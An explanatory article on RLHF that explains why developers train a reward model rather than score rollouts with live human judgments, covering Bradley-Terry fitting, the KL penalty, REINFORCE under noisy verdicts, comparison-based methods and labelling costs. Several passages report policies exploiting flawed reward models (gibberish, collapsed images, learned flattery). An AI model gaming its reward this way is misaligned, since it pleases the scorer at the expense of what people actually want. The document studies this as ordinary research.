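# Why RLHF trains a reward model instead of asking people during training

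## How RLHF turns human judgments into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system toward goals that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula, such as a good summary or a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers applied it to language models within two years, and ChatGPT made it widely known. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

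RLHF's training algorithm needs only a number for each output, and a person could look at the output and supply one. Developers instead collect a limited set of human judgments, fit a separate reward model to them, and use its scores to train the original model.

### Policies, rollouts and rewards

The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. For a language model, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. A *rollout* is one output sampled from the policy during training, which is a single response for a language model or a whole episode of play for a game-playing system.

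The *reward* is a number attached to the rollout. The algorithm makes an output more likely if its reward is positive and less likely if it is negative, regardless of where the number came from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment, like the score in a video game. A chatbot's conversation has no score, so RLHF uses a *reward model*, a fitted model that takes in any output and returns a number. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert describes this model as taking over the environment's role.

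### The standard pipeline

InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, is the usual reference case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built it in stages:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts and gave the starting model.
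2. For some 33,000 prompts, the researchers sampled between four and nine responses each, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst.
3. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. It was itself a language model, with the final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number.
4. They then trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The policy produced a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy. This happened 256,000 times.

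No person judged any of those 256,000 rollouts for the update. Labelers still preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

For training, the contractors ranked responses rather than grading them, although a grade looks closer to the numerical reward the algorithm needs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that when people were asked for absolute numbers in early experiments, they struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Synthetic tests suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. Ranking several responses at once also saves labor, because the person reads the prompt only once. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

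Those 36 comparisons carry less information than 36 separate judgments would, since they all come from one person's ranking of responses to one prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

### From comparisons to scores

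A comparison gives only an order, so the pipeline needs some rule for turning orders into numbers. The usual choice is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden score $r$, and that the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one output to the other:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

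The symbol $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two outputs have equal scores, the probability is 0.5. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, a gap of 2 about 0.88, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary and developers set it by convention. Ouyang's group shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations had an average score of zero.

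Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its score gaps predict the recorded choices well. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that fitting tries to make small) is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores response A one point above response B. If the labeler also chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the fitting step widens the gap a little. If the labeler chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the step pushes the scores in the opposite direction, nearly three times as strongly.

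The formula is useful when people disagree because the size of the gap reflects how much they disagree. If three labelers in four prefer A, the loss over all four answers is smallest at a gap of about 1.1, where the predicted probability equals 0.75.

Bradley-Terry makes assumptions about people that don't always hold. If majorities of a group prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three preferences. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing, and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one. The formula also implies that raters' mistakes vanish as the gap between scores grows, but a tired or careless rater can err even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

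### The penalty for drifting

The policy does not train on the raw score. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues give, the reward is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The subtracted term grows as the policy makes a response more likely than the starting model did. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, hence the name *KL penalty*.

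InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$, which is small, but the penalty adds up across tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose the policy has made each token in a 200-token response about 28% more likely than before. The logarithm of the ratio is then about 0.25 per token and 50 for the whole response. The penalty is 0.02 times 50, or one point of reward, which is enough to cancel a score gap that corresponds to a 73% preference.

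The KL penalty is there mostly because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it was trained on. Its training comparisons cover outputs of the starting model and closely related models, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* says that without the penalty, optimization can produce gibberish that the reward model scores highly. A person reading each rollout would usually rate gibberish poorly, so the penalty is needed partly because the reward model has replaced that person. Ziegler's group also used it to keep outputs varied, and in their style experiments they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent.

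The KL penalty has since become less common, and Lambert notes that many training setups for reasoning models turn it off entirely. Those setups often base the reward on whether an answer can be verified as correct, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and this check does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point.

### Amortized judgment

This arrangement is *amortized judgment*. Developers pay for human judgments once, train a reward model on them, and reuse that model at little extra cost. Scoring each rollout still takes compute because it has to pass through the reward model, which may itself be a large network.

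The word comes from *amortized inference*, a term that Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used for doing computation in advance so that many later questions can be answered quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argued that human brains do something similar. They observe that exact repeats of a question are rare, but related questions are common. The same is true in RLHF training, where the reward model will almost never score a response that a labeler has already judged. A lookup table of past judgments would therefore be nearly useless, and the judgments help only to the extent that they generalize to new responses.

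The alternative to training a reward model is the *live query*, in which a person judges an output the policy has just produced and their answer serves directly as the training signal. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) describes asking a human teacher to evaluate the reward in every round as the naive approach, and proposes fitting a reward function to a small, informative set of answers.

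People can keep judging new outputs during RLHF training without scoring every rollout themselves. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues sent new outputs to labelers throughout training and refitted the reward model 19 times. On one dataset, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model had seen only the starting model's outputs. The labelers' answers became training data for the reward model, which still scored every rollout.

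A hand-written reward is a formula that a programmer fixes in advance. It takes even less compute to run than a reward model and needs no labelers, but formulas capture vague goals poorly. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer could write a simple function of the robot's sensor readings, but training would often produce behavior that scores well on the function without doing what the programmer wanted. The same group trained a simulated robot to do backflips from about an hour of human comparisons, though they had no clear idea how to write that reward by hand. Ziegler's group likewise targeted language tasks where programmed rewards poorly approximate the real goal. A reward model is worth considering only where people can judge something that no available formula captures.

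### The argument for amortizing

For such goals, the argument for using a reward model instead of asking people during training depends on five premises. The following sections test each one against experimental results.

1. Training needs very many scores. Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million rollouts to train a policy.
2. People are too costly and too slow to supply them all. Christiano and colleagues call direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.
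3. People's answers are noisy, so a single answer is a shaky basis for an update. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, on a task where coin flips would agree half the time.
4. A model can generalize from a few answers to the many outputs that nobody has judged. In a simulation where a sentiment classifier played the part of the human, Ziegler's group found that 20,000 to 60,000 queries trained a policy nearly as well as unlimited access to the classifier's own scores.
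5. The model's errors stay tolerable while the policy trains against it.

If all five hold, human effort does more good in fitting a reward model than in scoring rollouts.

People usually justify the reward model by the number of human judgments RLHF would otherwise need and their cost. These reasons rule out asking a person about every rollout, but they don't rule out asking about a well-chosen few, or training the policy on comparisons with no separate reward model, as direct preference methods do. Of the three reasons, only the noise in human judgments could favor a reward model even if human labor were free and instant. Whether it does is less clear, since an algorithm that updates on thousands of noisy scores also averages out some of the noise.

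The case for a reward model therefore depends mostly on whether it generalizes and whether its errors are tolerable, and the sources disagree about this. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF Deciphered* that an accurate reward model would need an impractical amount of feedback, and that models fitted to the amounts available assign wrong values to inputs unlike their training data. Ouyang's results on generalization across people are more encouraging. Reward models fitted to some labelers predicted the choices of others with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on. But accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons cannot show whether the errors are tolerable, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores high, including outputs that score high by mistake. A reward model that is right on most ordinary pairs can still be wrong on the outputs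 the policy ends up producing.

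## Why policy gradients can learn from a live human score

PPO, the algorithm that trained InstructGPT, is a *policy gradient method*. These methods use a rollout's score only to multiply a quantity computed from the policy, so the score can come from a person's click instead of a reward model. Noise in the person's answers slows learning, but the average update still points in the right direction.

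### Deriving the REINFORCE estimator

The simplest policy gradient method is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. Take a single prompt $x$, and let $R(y)$ be the score of response $y$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training tries to raise its average score:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

To do that, the algorithm needs the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, which collects the derivatives of $J$ with respect to every parameter. Changing the parameters changes how likely each response is, but it doesn't change how good the response is. So the derivative falls on $\pi_\theta$ alone:

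$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

No computer can evaluate this sum directly, because it runs over every possible response. But the derivative of $\log f$ is the derivative of $f$ divided by $f$, which means that $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

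The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, so sampling can estimate it. The algorithm samples a response, obtains its score, and multiplies that score by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. Each product is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient, so the mean of many products converges on the true value.

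For a language model, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, which the model computes anyway. The core of the code Lambert gives is three lines long. It adds up these log-probabilities, multiplies the sum by the score, and differentiates the result, treating the score as a constant.

The derivation doesn't require differentiating $R$ or assuming that it has a formula, so the reward could come from a database lookup, the outcome of a chess game or a person pressing a button. The KL penalty can still be included, because the computer can calculate it from the two models' probabilities and subtract it from the person's score.

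REINFORCE also allows the algorithm to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from every score. Because the probabilities of all responses always add up to one, the subtracted term averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting a baseline from the score leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and a well-chosen baseline makes individual estimates vary much less. One common choice is the average score of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. If people supply the scores, using this baseline requires them to judge several responses to each prompt.

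### What noise does to the gradient

Suppose that a person gives a yes or a no, and that the same response gets a yes on some occasions and a no on others. Write $V$ for the verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no) and $R(y)$ for the long-run share of yeses that response $y$ receives. Averaging over the person's noise first and the policy's sampling second gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

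The gradient estimate equals the gradient of the approval rate in expectation, even though the algorithm never receives that rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased, but only with respect to what people approve of. If raters reliably approve of flattery, live verdicts will train the model to flatter.

Even noise that biases the verdicts can leave the gradient's direction unchanged. Suppose each response is either right or wrong, and the judge passes a share $a$ of wrong responses and fails a share $b$ of right ones, with error rates that don't depend on the particular response. The average verdict is then $a + (1 - a - b)R(y)$. The constant $a$ drops out of the expected gradient, as a baseline does, and the gradient shrinks by the factor $1 - a - b$ but keeps its direction. At error rates of 30% each, the factor is 0.4. Someone who knows the error rates can undo the shrinkage. *Reinforcement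 Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar correction to an automated judge that decides from the screen whether an agent has finished its task.

Experiments on language models suggest that training can tolerate errors of this sort. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs in which the rewards were wrong at set rates, and measures the results with unit tests, which automatically check whether code works. The best score during training was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, and 0.869 with both at 30%. At 50% the rewards carry no information about correctness, yet the score still peaked at 0.781. Feedback on correctness therefore added only about 0.11, and raising the error rates to 30% lost roughly a fifth of that. All the runs used the same random seed, and some noisier settings beat cleaner ones, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02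 means little.

### A worked example with two responses

The smallest possible case shows what a reward model can gain over a live verdict, and what it can lose. A policy chooses between response A and response B, and it samples each half the time. People approve of A with probability 0.7 and of B with probability 0.5. One parameter controls the choice: the logit $\theta$, where the probability of A is $p = \sigma(\theta)$. The true gradient is

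$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(0.7 - 0.5) = 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$$

The derivative of the expected score is positive, so training should make A more likely. REINFORCE estimates this derivative by multiplying each score by $+0.5$ when the policy sampled A and by $-0.5$ when it sampled B, because these are the derivatives of the log-probabilities of A and B.

With live verdicts and no baseline, a sample gives $+0.5$ with probability 0.35 (A, approved), $-0.5$ with probability 0.25 (B, approved), and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.05, which equals the true gradient. The variance is $0.15 - 0.0025 = 0.1475$, which is large for such a small mean. For the true gradient to be two standard errors from zero, the standard error must fall to 0.025, which takes $0.1475 / 0.025^2 = 236$ samples. The table gives the same calculation for other sources of the score.

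| Source of the score | Baseline | Expected gradient | Variance per sample | Samples for a standard error of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live yes/no verdicts | none | 0.05 | 0.1475 | 236 |
| Live yes/no verdicts | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.0575 | 92 |
| Reward model, exact approval rates | none | 0.05 | 0.09 | 144 |
| Reward model, exact approval rates | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward model, scores 0.5 for A and 0.55 for B | 0.6 | −0.0125 | 0.0014 | 3 |

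Most of the variance in the first row comes from the policy's random choice between A and B. Even with a reward model that returns the exact approval rates, this choice makes the estimate jump between $+0.35$ and $-0.25$, so training without a baseline still needs 144 samples. A baseline of 0.6, the average approval rate, removes this variance completely. The remaining 92 samples are needed because the person is inconsistent. The perfect reward model avoids them, since with the baseline a single sample of either response gives exactly 0.05.

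The reward model in the last row ranks the two responses in the wrong order. It scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.55, so the expected gradient is $0.25 \times (0.5 - 0.55) = -0.0125$, and training makes the worse response more likely. Three samples bring the standard error down to 0.025, but even with a million samples the estimate would still converge to the wrong value. With 15 or more live verdicts, the typical error is smaller than this reward model's permanent error of 0.0625.

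In a real run, the 92 verdicts needn't all be collected before the first update. If each update is small, the policy hardly changes from one to the next, and the noise in successive updates largely cancels. Bias accumulates because it shifts each update in the same direction. If training continues to the end, the live verdicts move the policy's approval rate from 0.6 toward 0.7, while the faulty reward model moves it toward 0.5. A reward model therefore reduces variance but can introduce bias, and whether it helps overall depends on how large its errors are on the outputs the policy samples.

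*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proves that if a yes/no judge disagrees with the correct verdict on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the policy's samples, the error in the expected gradient is at most $G\epsilon$, where $G$ is the greatest length that $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ can have. In the example $G$ is 0.5, so a substitute for the person must disagree with them on at least 10% of samples before it can reverse the gradient. A judge that said yes to A half the time and to B 55% of the time would disagree on at least 12.5% of samples, and its gradient error would be 0.0625, exactly the maximum for 12.5% disagreement. Because $\epsilon$ is measured on samples from the current policy, accuracy on older comparisons doesn't bound it.

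### What a differentiable reward would add

Unlike a person, a reward model can provide derivatives of its score. It is a neural network, so a computer can calculate how the score would respond to a small change in any part of the input. If that information flowed back into the policy, training would get far more from each rollout than one number.

Standard RLHF for language models doesn't backpropagate from the reward model into the language model, because sampling blocks the gradient. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and then a random draw picks one. A tiny change in the parameters shifts the probabilities slightly but usually leaves the chosen token the same, so the score doesn't change. Occasionally the token changes and the score jumps. Neither case gives a useful derivative. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) states that gradients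 pass through everything inside the transformer, including across positions in the text, and stop only where the model samples a token. *MaskGAN* (2018) dealt with the same obstacle before RLHF was applied to language models. It trained a text generator against a second network that tried to detect the generator's output, and it used policy gradients because of the sampling step, even though the second network was differentiable.

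Image generators are different because pixel values vary continuously. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in a series of differentiable steps. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) passed the derivative of the score back through those steps into the model's parameters. On a score for aesthetic quality, this was over 200 times faster than a policy gradient method.

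The method has its own problems. When Clark and colleagues sent the gradient back through all 50 steps, it could explode, and differentiating only the last step made the most efficient use of compute. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, add that current image models are too large to keep every step's intermediate values in memory, so they send the gradient through a few selected steps instead. Using the reward model's gradient can also make its mistakes easier to exploit. Clark's fine-tuned models first produced better pictures, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring image. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier hypothesis that gradient-based methods are more prone to this. But in its own reinforcement learning experiments, policies exploited flawed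 rewards across a wide range of settings, so withholding the gradient does not solve the problem.

Some methods do force a gradient through text. One feeds the reward model an average of token representations, weighted by their probabilities, in place of the sampled token. The average is differentiable, but it isn't text, so the reward model can't be expected to score it reliably. Another method scores the sampled token but sends the gradient back through the average, which makes the gradient inaccurate. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes this dilemma and tries to balance the two errors.

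Even for images, the advantage may be smaller than the factor of 200 suggests. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) generates two slightly different images from the same starting noise and scores both. It multiplies the difference between the images by the difference between the scores, and trains the model to move in that direction. This needs no derivative of the reward. Using the reward model's true gradient instead gave a best score of 83.7 on a test of how well images match their prompts, compared with 84.3 for the paper's method.

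The method only needs to know which of two images is better, so a person can provide the feedback. One of the researchers judged 3,200 pairs of newly generated images in about four hours, over 50 rounds of training, with no reward model and no stored preference data. The evidence that this worked is a set of sample images that improve from round to round, judged by one person who was also an author. This shows that a modern image model can be trained on live human feedback, but it reveals little about how good the result is. The method also doesn't carry over directly to text, because the difference between two text responses isn't a direction in which a model can move.

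### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

REINFORCE needs a number for each rollout, but people are better at comparing outputs than at scoring them. The simplest way to turn a comparison into a number is to score a rollout 1 if the person prefers it to an output from a fixed opponent, and 0 if not. By the argument above, the expected gradient is then the gradient of the win rate against that opponent.

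An action can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) gives an example in which one action always earns a reward of 1, and another earns 10 with probability 0.1 and slightly less than 1, say 0.9, the rest of the time. The second action averages 1.81, but a person who sees one outcome of each will prefer the first nine times in ten. The paper proposes showing people batches of outcomes and asking which batch is better overall. With these numbers, seven outcomes per batch are enough for the second action to win more than half the time. In the paper's simulation of a similar problem, batches of two and four led to the wrong policy, and larger batches led to the right one.

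Their algorithm finds the best last action through repeated comparisons, then works backward to the first. They prove that it identifies the optimal policy with high probability if the batch size is at least on the order of $D^2/\Delta^2$, where $D$ is the largest possible reward and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and any other. In the simulation, it learned almost as fast as a standard algorithm that was given the true rewards. The proof assumes that the person always picks the batch with the higher average reward. It also covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, and the number of rollouts grows with the number of states and the cube of the number of actions. This rules out language models if every partial text is a state and every token is an action.

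Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, drop the restriction to finite lists. "Zeroth-order" means that the method estimates a gradient from the values of a function alone, without derivatives. Each update works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a random direction $v$ and makes a second policy by moving the parameters a distance $\mu$ along it.
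2. It samples $N$ pairs of rollouts, with one rollout in each pair from the current policy and one from the shifted policy.
3. $M$ people judge each pair, and the algorithm records the share $p$ who prefer the shifted policy's rollout.
4. It converts each share into a difference in reward by running the preference formula backwards. Under the Bradley-Terry model the difference is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so if 650 people in 1,000 prefer the shifted rollout, the estimated difference is 0.62.
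5. The average of these differences over the $N$ pairs estimates how much better the shifted policy is. The algorithm multiplies it by $\frac{d}{\mu} v$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, and takes a step in the resulting direction.

Each step moves the policy toward the shifted version if that version is better and in the opposite direction if it is worse. Averaged over many random directions, these steps approximate the policy gradient.

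The third step asks $M$ people because the formula contains a logarithm. REINFORCE only multiplies by the verdict, so a single noisy answer is still correct on average. Here the algorithm applies a nonlinear function to the share, so noise in the share biases the result even when the share is correct on average. With one rater, the share is always 0 or 1 and the formula gives infinity. The algorithm caps extreme shares to avoid this, but a bias of order $1/\sqrt{M}$ remains. The factor $d/\mu$ magnifies that bias, so the shift $\mu$ can't be too small.

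The theorem requires $M$ to be at least of order $H^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a rollout. It then bounds the expected squared length of the gradient after $T$ updates by a quantity of order

$$d\left(\frac{H}{T} + d\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}} + H\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}\right)$$

As all three terms shrink, the policy approaches a point where no small change improves it, though this may be only a local optimum. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the bound to $\epsilon$ requires about $H^2d^3/\epsilon^2$ pairs per update and $d^4/\epsilon^2$ people per pair. The whole run needs about $d^8H^3/\epsilon^5$ judgments, so doubling the number of parameters, $d$, multiplies the total by 256.

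These are worst-case guarantees, and the experiments used far fewer judgments. The test problem was a five-by-five grid with 20 moves per episode, and the policy had one parameter for each square and direction, or 100 in all. With $\epsilon = 1$, the formulas require about $4 \times 10^{16}$ judgments per update. The simulation used a million, with 1,000 simulated raters judging each of 1,000 pairs. The final policy earned an average of 1.94, against 1.80 for a reward model with PPO, though the error margins of 0.09 overlap. In a variant with only 100 raters per pair and a different preference formula, the gap was wider, at 2.02 against 1.63.

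A sequel, *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025), removes the logarithm. It takes a majority vote on which policy is better and steps toward the winner, without estimating by how much. The method doesn't require the formula behind people's preferences, only that better rollouts win more often. The proof again relies on many comparisons per update, but Zhang and Ying used one per update in simulations of two walking robots. Their policies reached average returns of 1,589 and 3,055, while a reward model with PPO, on the same feedback, reached 9 and 195 and ended up worse than the policy it had started from. The reward model was at a disadvantage because it was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, whereas RLHF for language models starts from a pretrained network that already represents a great deal about text. The feedback also came from a simulated rater that answered according to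 the true reward, which is easier to learn from than a person's feedback.

RLHF therefore does not strictly need a reward model. REINFORCE can use a live human score directly, and Zhang and Ying's algorithms learn from live comparisons with a proof of convergence. But these methods need fresh human judgments at every update, which Zhang and Ying name as the main practical limit of their 2024 method. One remedy they suggest is to have an AI judge answer in place of people, but the policy would then again learn from people only through a trained model.

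## How many judgments training needs and how long people take

Live human scores work in principle, but only if people can supply enough of them in time. Three separate quantities matter here, and the complaint that human feedback is expensive mixes them up. *Labor* is the person-hours people spend judging. *Delay* is how long each update waits for its scores. *Reuse* is how many times one set of judgments can be used, within a run and across runs.

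Take a run of $U$ updates with $B$ rollouts each. If one judgment takes time $t$ and $W$ raters work in parallel, then

$$\text{labor} = U \cdot B \cdot t, \qquad \text{delay per update} \approx t \cdot \max(B/W,\ 1)$$

Adding raters reduces only the delay, and it stops helping once every rollout has its own rater, because each rater still needs time to read.

### What judgments cost in 2017

Christiano and colleagues cut recordings of simulated robots and Atari games into clips of 1 to 2 seconds, showed contractors two clips at a time, and asked which was better. The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which the answer time still grew roughly in proportion to clip length. With shorter clips, the contractors needed a while just to understand the situation.

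The main experiments with human raters used 700 answers for a robotics task and 5,500 for an Atari game. Giving these answers took people between 30 minutes and 5 hours. People gave feedback on under 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The paper estimates that learning a reward model reduced the human interaction needed by a factor of about 1,000.

The Atari figures allow a rough check. Each agent trained for 50 million timesteps, and each clip covered 25. Dividing all of that play into pairs of clips would give a million comparisons, and people judged 5,500, or 0.55%. By this count, the reduction is a factor of about 180, which is nearer to two orders of magnitude than three.

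It was still enough to make the method affordable. Five thousand answers took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing. At the same pace and wage, a million answers would take 1,000 hours and cost $7,250. The group concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns, since the labels already cost about as little as the computing.

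Those prices are from 2017 and were for easy questions. Contractors prepared for an Atari game by playing it for five minutes. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues studied people who watch an agent and block its dangerous moves. They estimated that overseeing 100 million frames of one Atari game would take a person at least a year.

### A language-model example

People take longer to judge a chatbot's response than a second of Pong. Suppose a training run makes 1,000 updates, each using 512 prompts with 8 rollouts per prompt. That is 4,096 rollouts to score per update, or about 4.1 million in all. At a minute each, scoring them would take people about 68,000 hours, or 34 years of full-time work for one person. Collecting 50,000 comparisons to train a reward model instead, also at a minute each, would take 833 hours, or about five months.

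With 500 raters working in parallel, scoring takes about 8 minutes per update, which adds up to 5.7 days if all 500 positions are staffed around the clock. With a single eight-hour shift, the same run takes 17 working days. Doubling the raters to 1,000 halves the delay, but the total labor is still 68,000 hours. With 4,096 raters, the delay falls to one minute per update, or 17 hours for the run, and hiring more people can't reduce it further.

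Even if ranking all eight responses to a prompt together halved the work, 34,000 hours would remain.

### Checking the assumptions

Recent reports give rollout counts both above and below the one in the example. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe for turning an open base model into an assistant, with RLHF as the last of eight stages. That stage sampled 5 responses to each of 768 prompts per iteration, and the team released the model from iteration 29. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, reports about 800 RLHF updates with 8 rollouts per prompt, but gives the batch as 128 prompts in one place and 256 in another. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 updates on mathematics problems. Automatic checks scored the rollouts, so this run shows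 how many scores training can use, but not that people have ever provided that many. Their standard batch was 768 rollouts, and the largest run used more.

| Run | Rollouts per update | Updates | Scores | Hours at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 4,096 | 1,000 | 4.1 million | 68,000 |
| *Rufus-Air*, RLHF stage | 3,840 | 29 | 0.11 million | 1,900 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade*, RLHF of an 8B model | 1,024 or 2,048 | 800 | 0.8 or 1.6 million | 14,000 or 27,000 |
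| Khatri and colleagues, largest 8B run | over 768 | 7,400 | over 5.6 million | over 94,000 |

In the second row, each iteration counts as one batch of rollouts, so the example is large for RLHF but not for reinforcement learning on language models in general.

The assumption of a minute per judgment is harder to check, but response lengths give a rough idea. *Rufus-Air* lists average response lengths for three public preference datasets. A pair of responses averages 152 tokens in total in HH-RLHF, 812 in HelpSteer3 and 1,679 in Arena Human Preference. At 240 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token, reading a pair takes about half a minute, two and a half minutes, and five minutes, respectively. This doesn't include reading the prompt, checking facts or deciding. A minute is plausible for short conversational replies but too little for the longer answers that people now expect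 from a chatbot.

Longer responses take more time to judge under either method, so they barely change the ratio of labor between the two. In the example, scoring responses during training takes 82 times as many judgments as collecting comparisons to train a reward model. If each comparison takes twice as long as a score, because the person reads two responses, scoring during training takes 41 times as much labor.

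*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an unsourced rule of thumb of $2 to $5 per comparison, with three annotators for each pair. At that price, 50,000 comparisons cost $100,000 to $250,000, and 4.1 million live judgments would cost about $8 million to $20 million. If the price covers all three annotators and each spends a minute, the rate is $40 to $100 per hour of judging. That is high for ordinary annotation work, so either the judgments take longer than a minute or much of the money goes to recruitment, checking and profit.

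Making fewer, larger updates may not save labor. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, tested different update sizes on mathematics problems, with 8 rollouts per prompt and between 64 and 4,096 prompts per update. From 64 to 1,024 prompts, how much the model learned depended on the total number of rollouts and hardly at all on how the researchers divided them into updates. Above that range, the largest batches no longer followed the same learning curve.

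Larger batches therefore reduce the number of waits but require the same number of scores. If the example used 500 updates of 8,192 rollouts, the labor would be the same, as would the total delay with 500 raters. Only a developer with more than 4,096 raters would finish sooner. The result also depends on raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, along with the batch size. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch size without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more rollouts to reach the same performance, which would mean 67% more labor if people scored rollouts during training.

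### Waiting for scores

A delay slows training less if the hardware can do useful work in the meantime. In *synchronous* training, the system generates a batch of rollouts, scores them and updates the policy before starting the next batch. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training framework, explains that a batch is complete only when its slowest rollout finishes, and most of the graphics processors (GPUs) stand idle until then. In a coding-agent task that *Heddle* (2026) reports, the slowest rollout took over four times as long as the median one.

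A reward model adds little to training time. According to *RLHFSpec* (2025), generating responses takes more than 68% of the time in RLHF, because the policy produces tokens one at a time. The reward model processes the finished response in a single pass. *Rufus-Air* used one machine for the reward model and eight for everything else.

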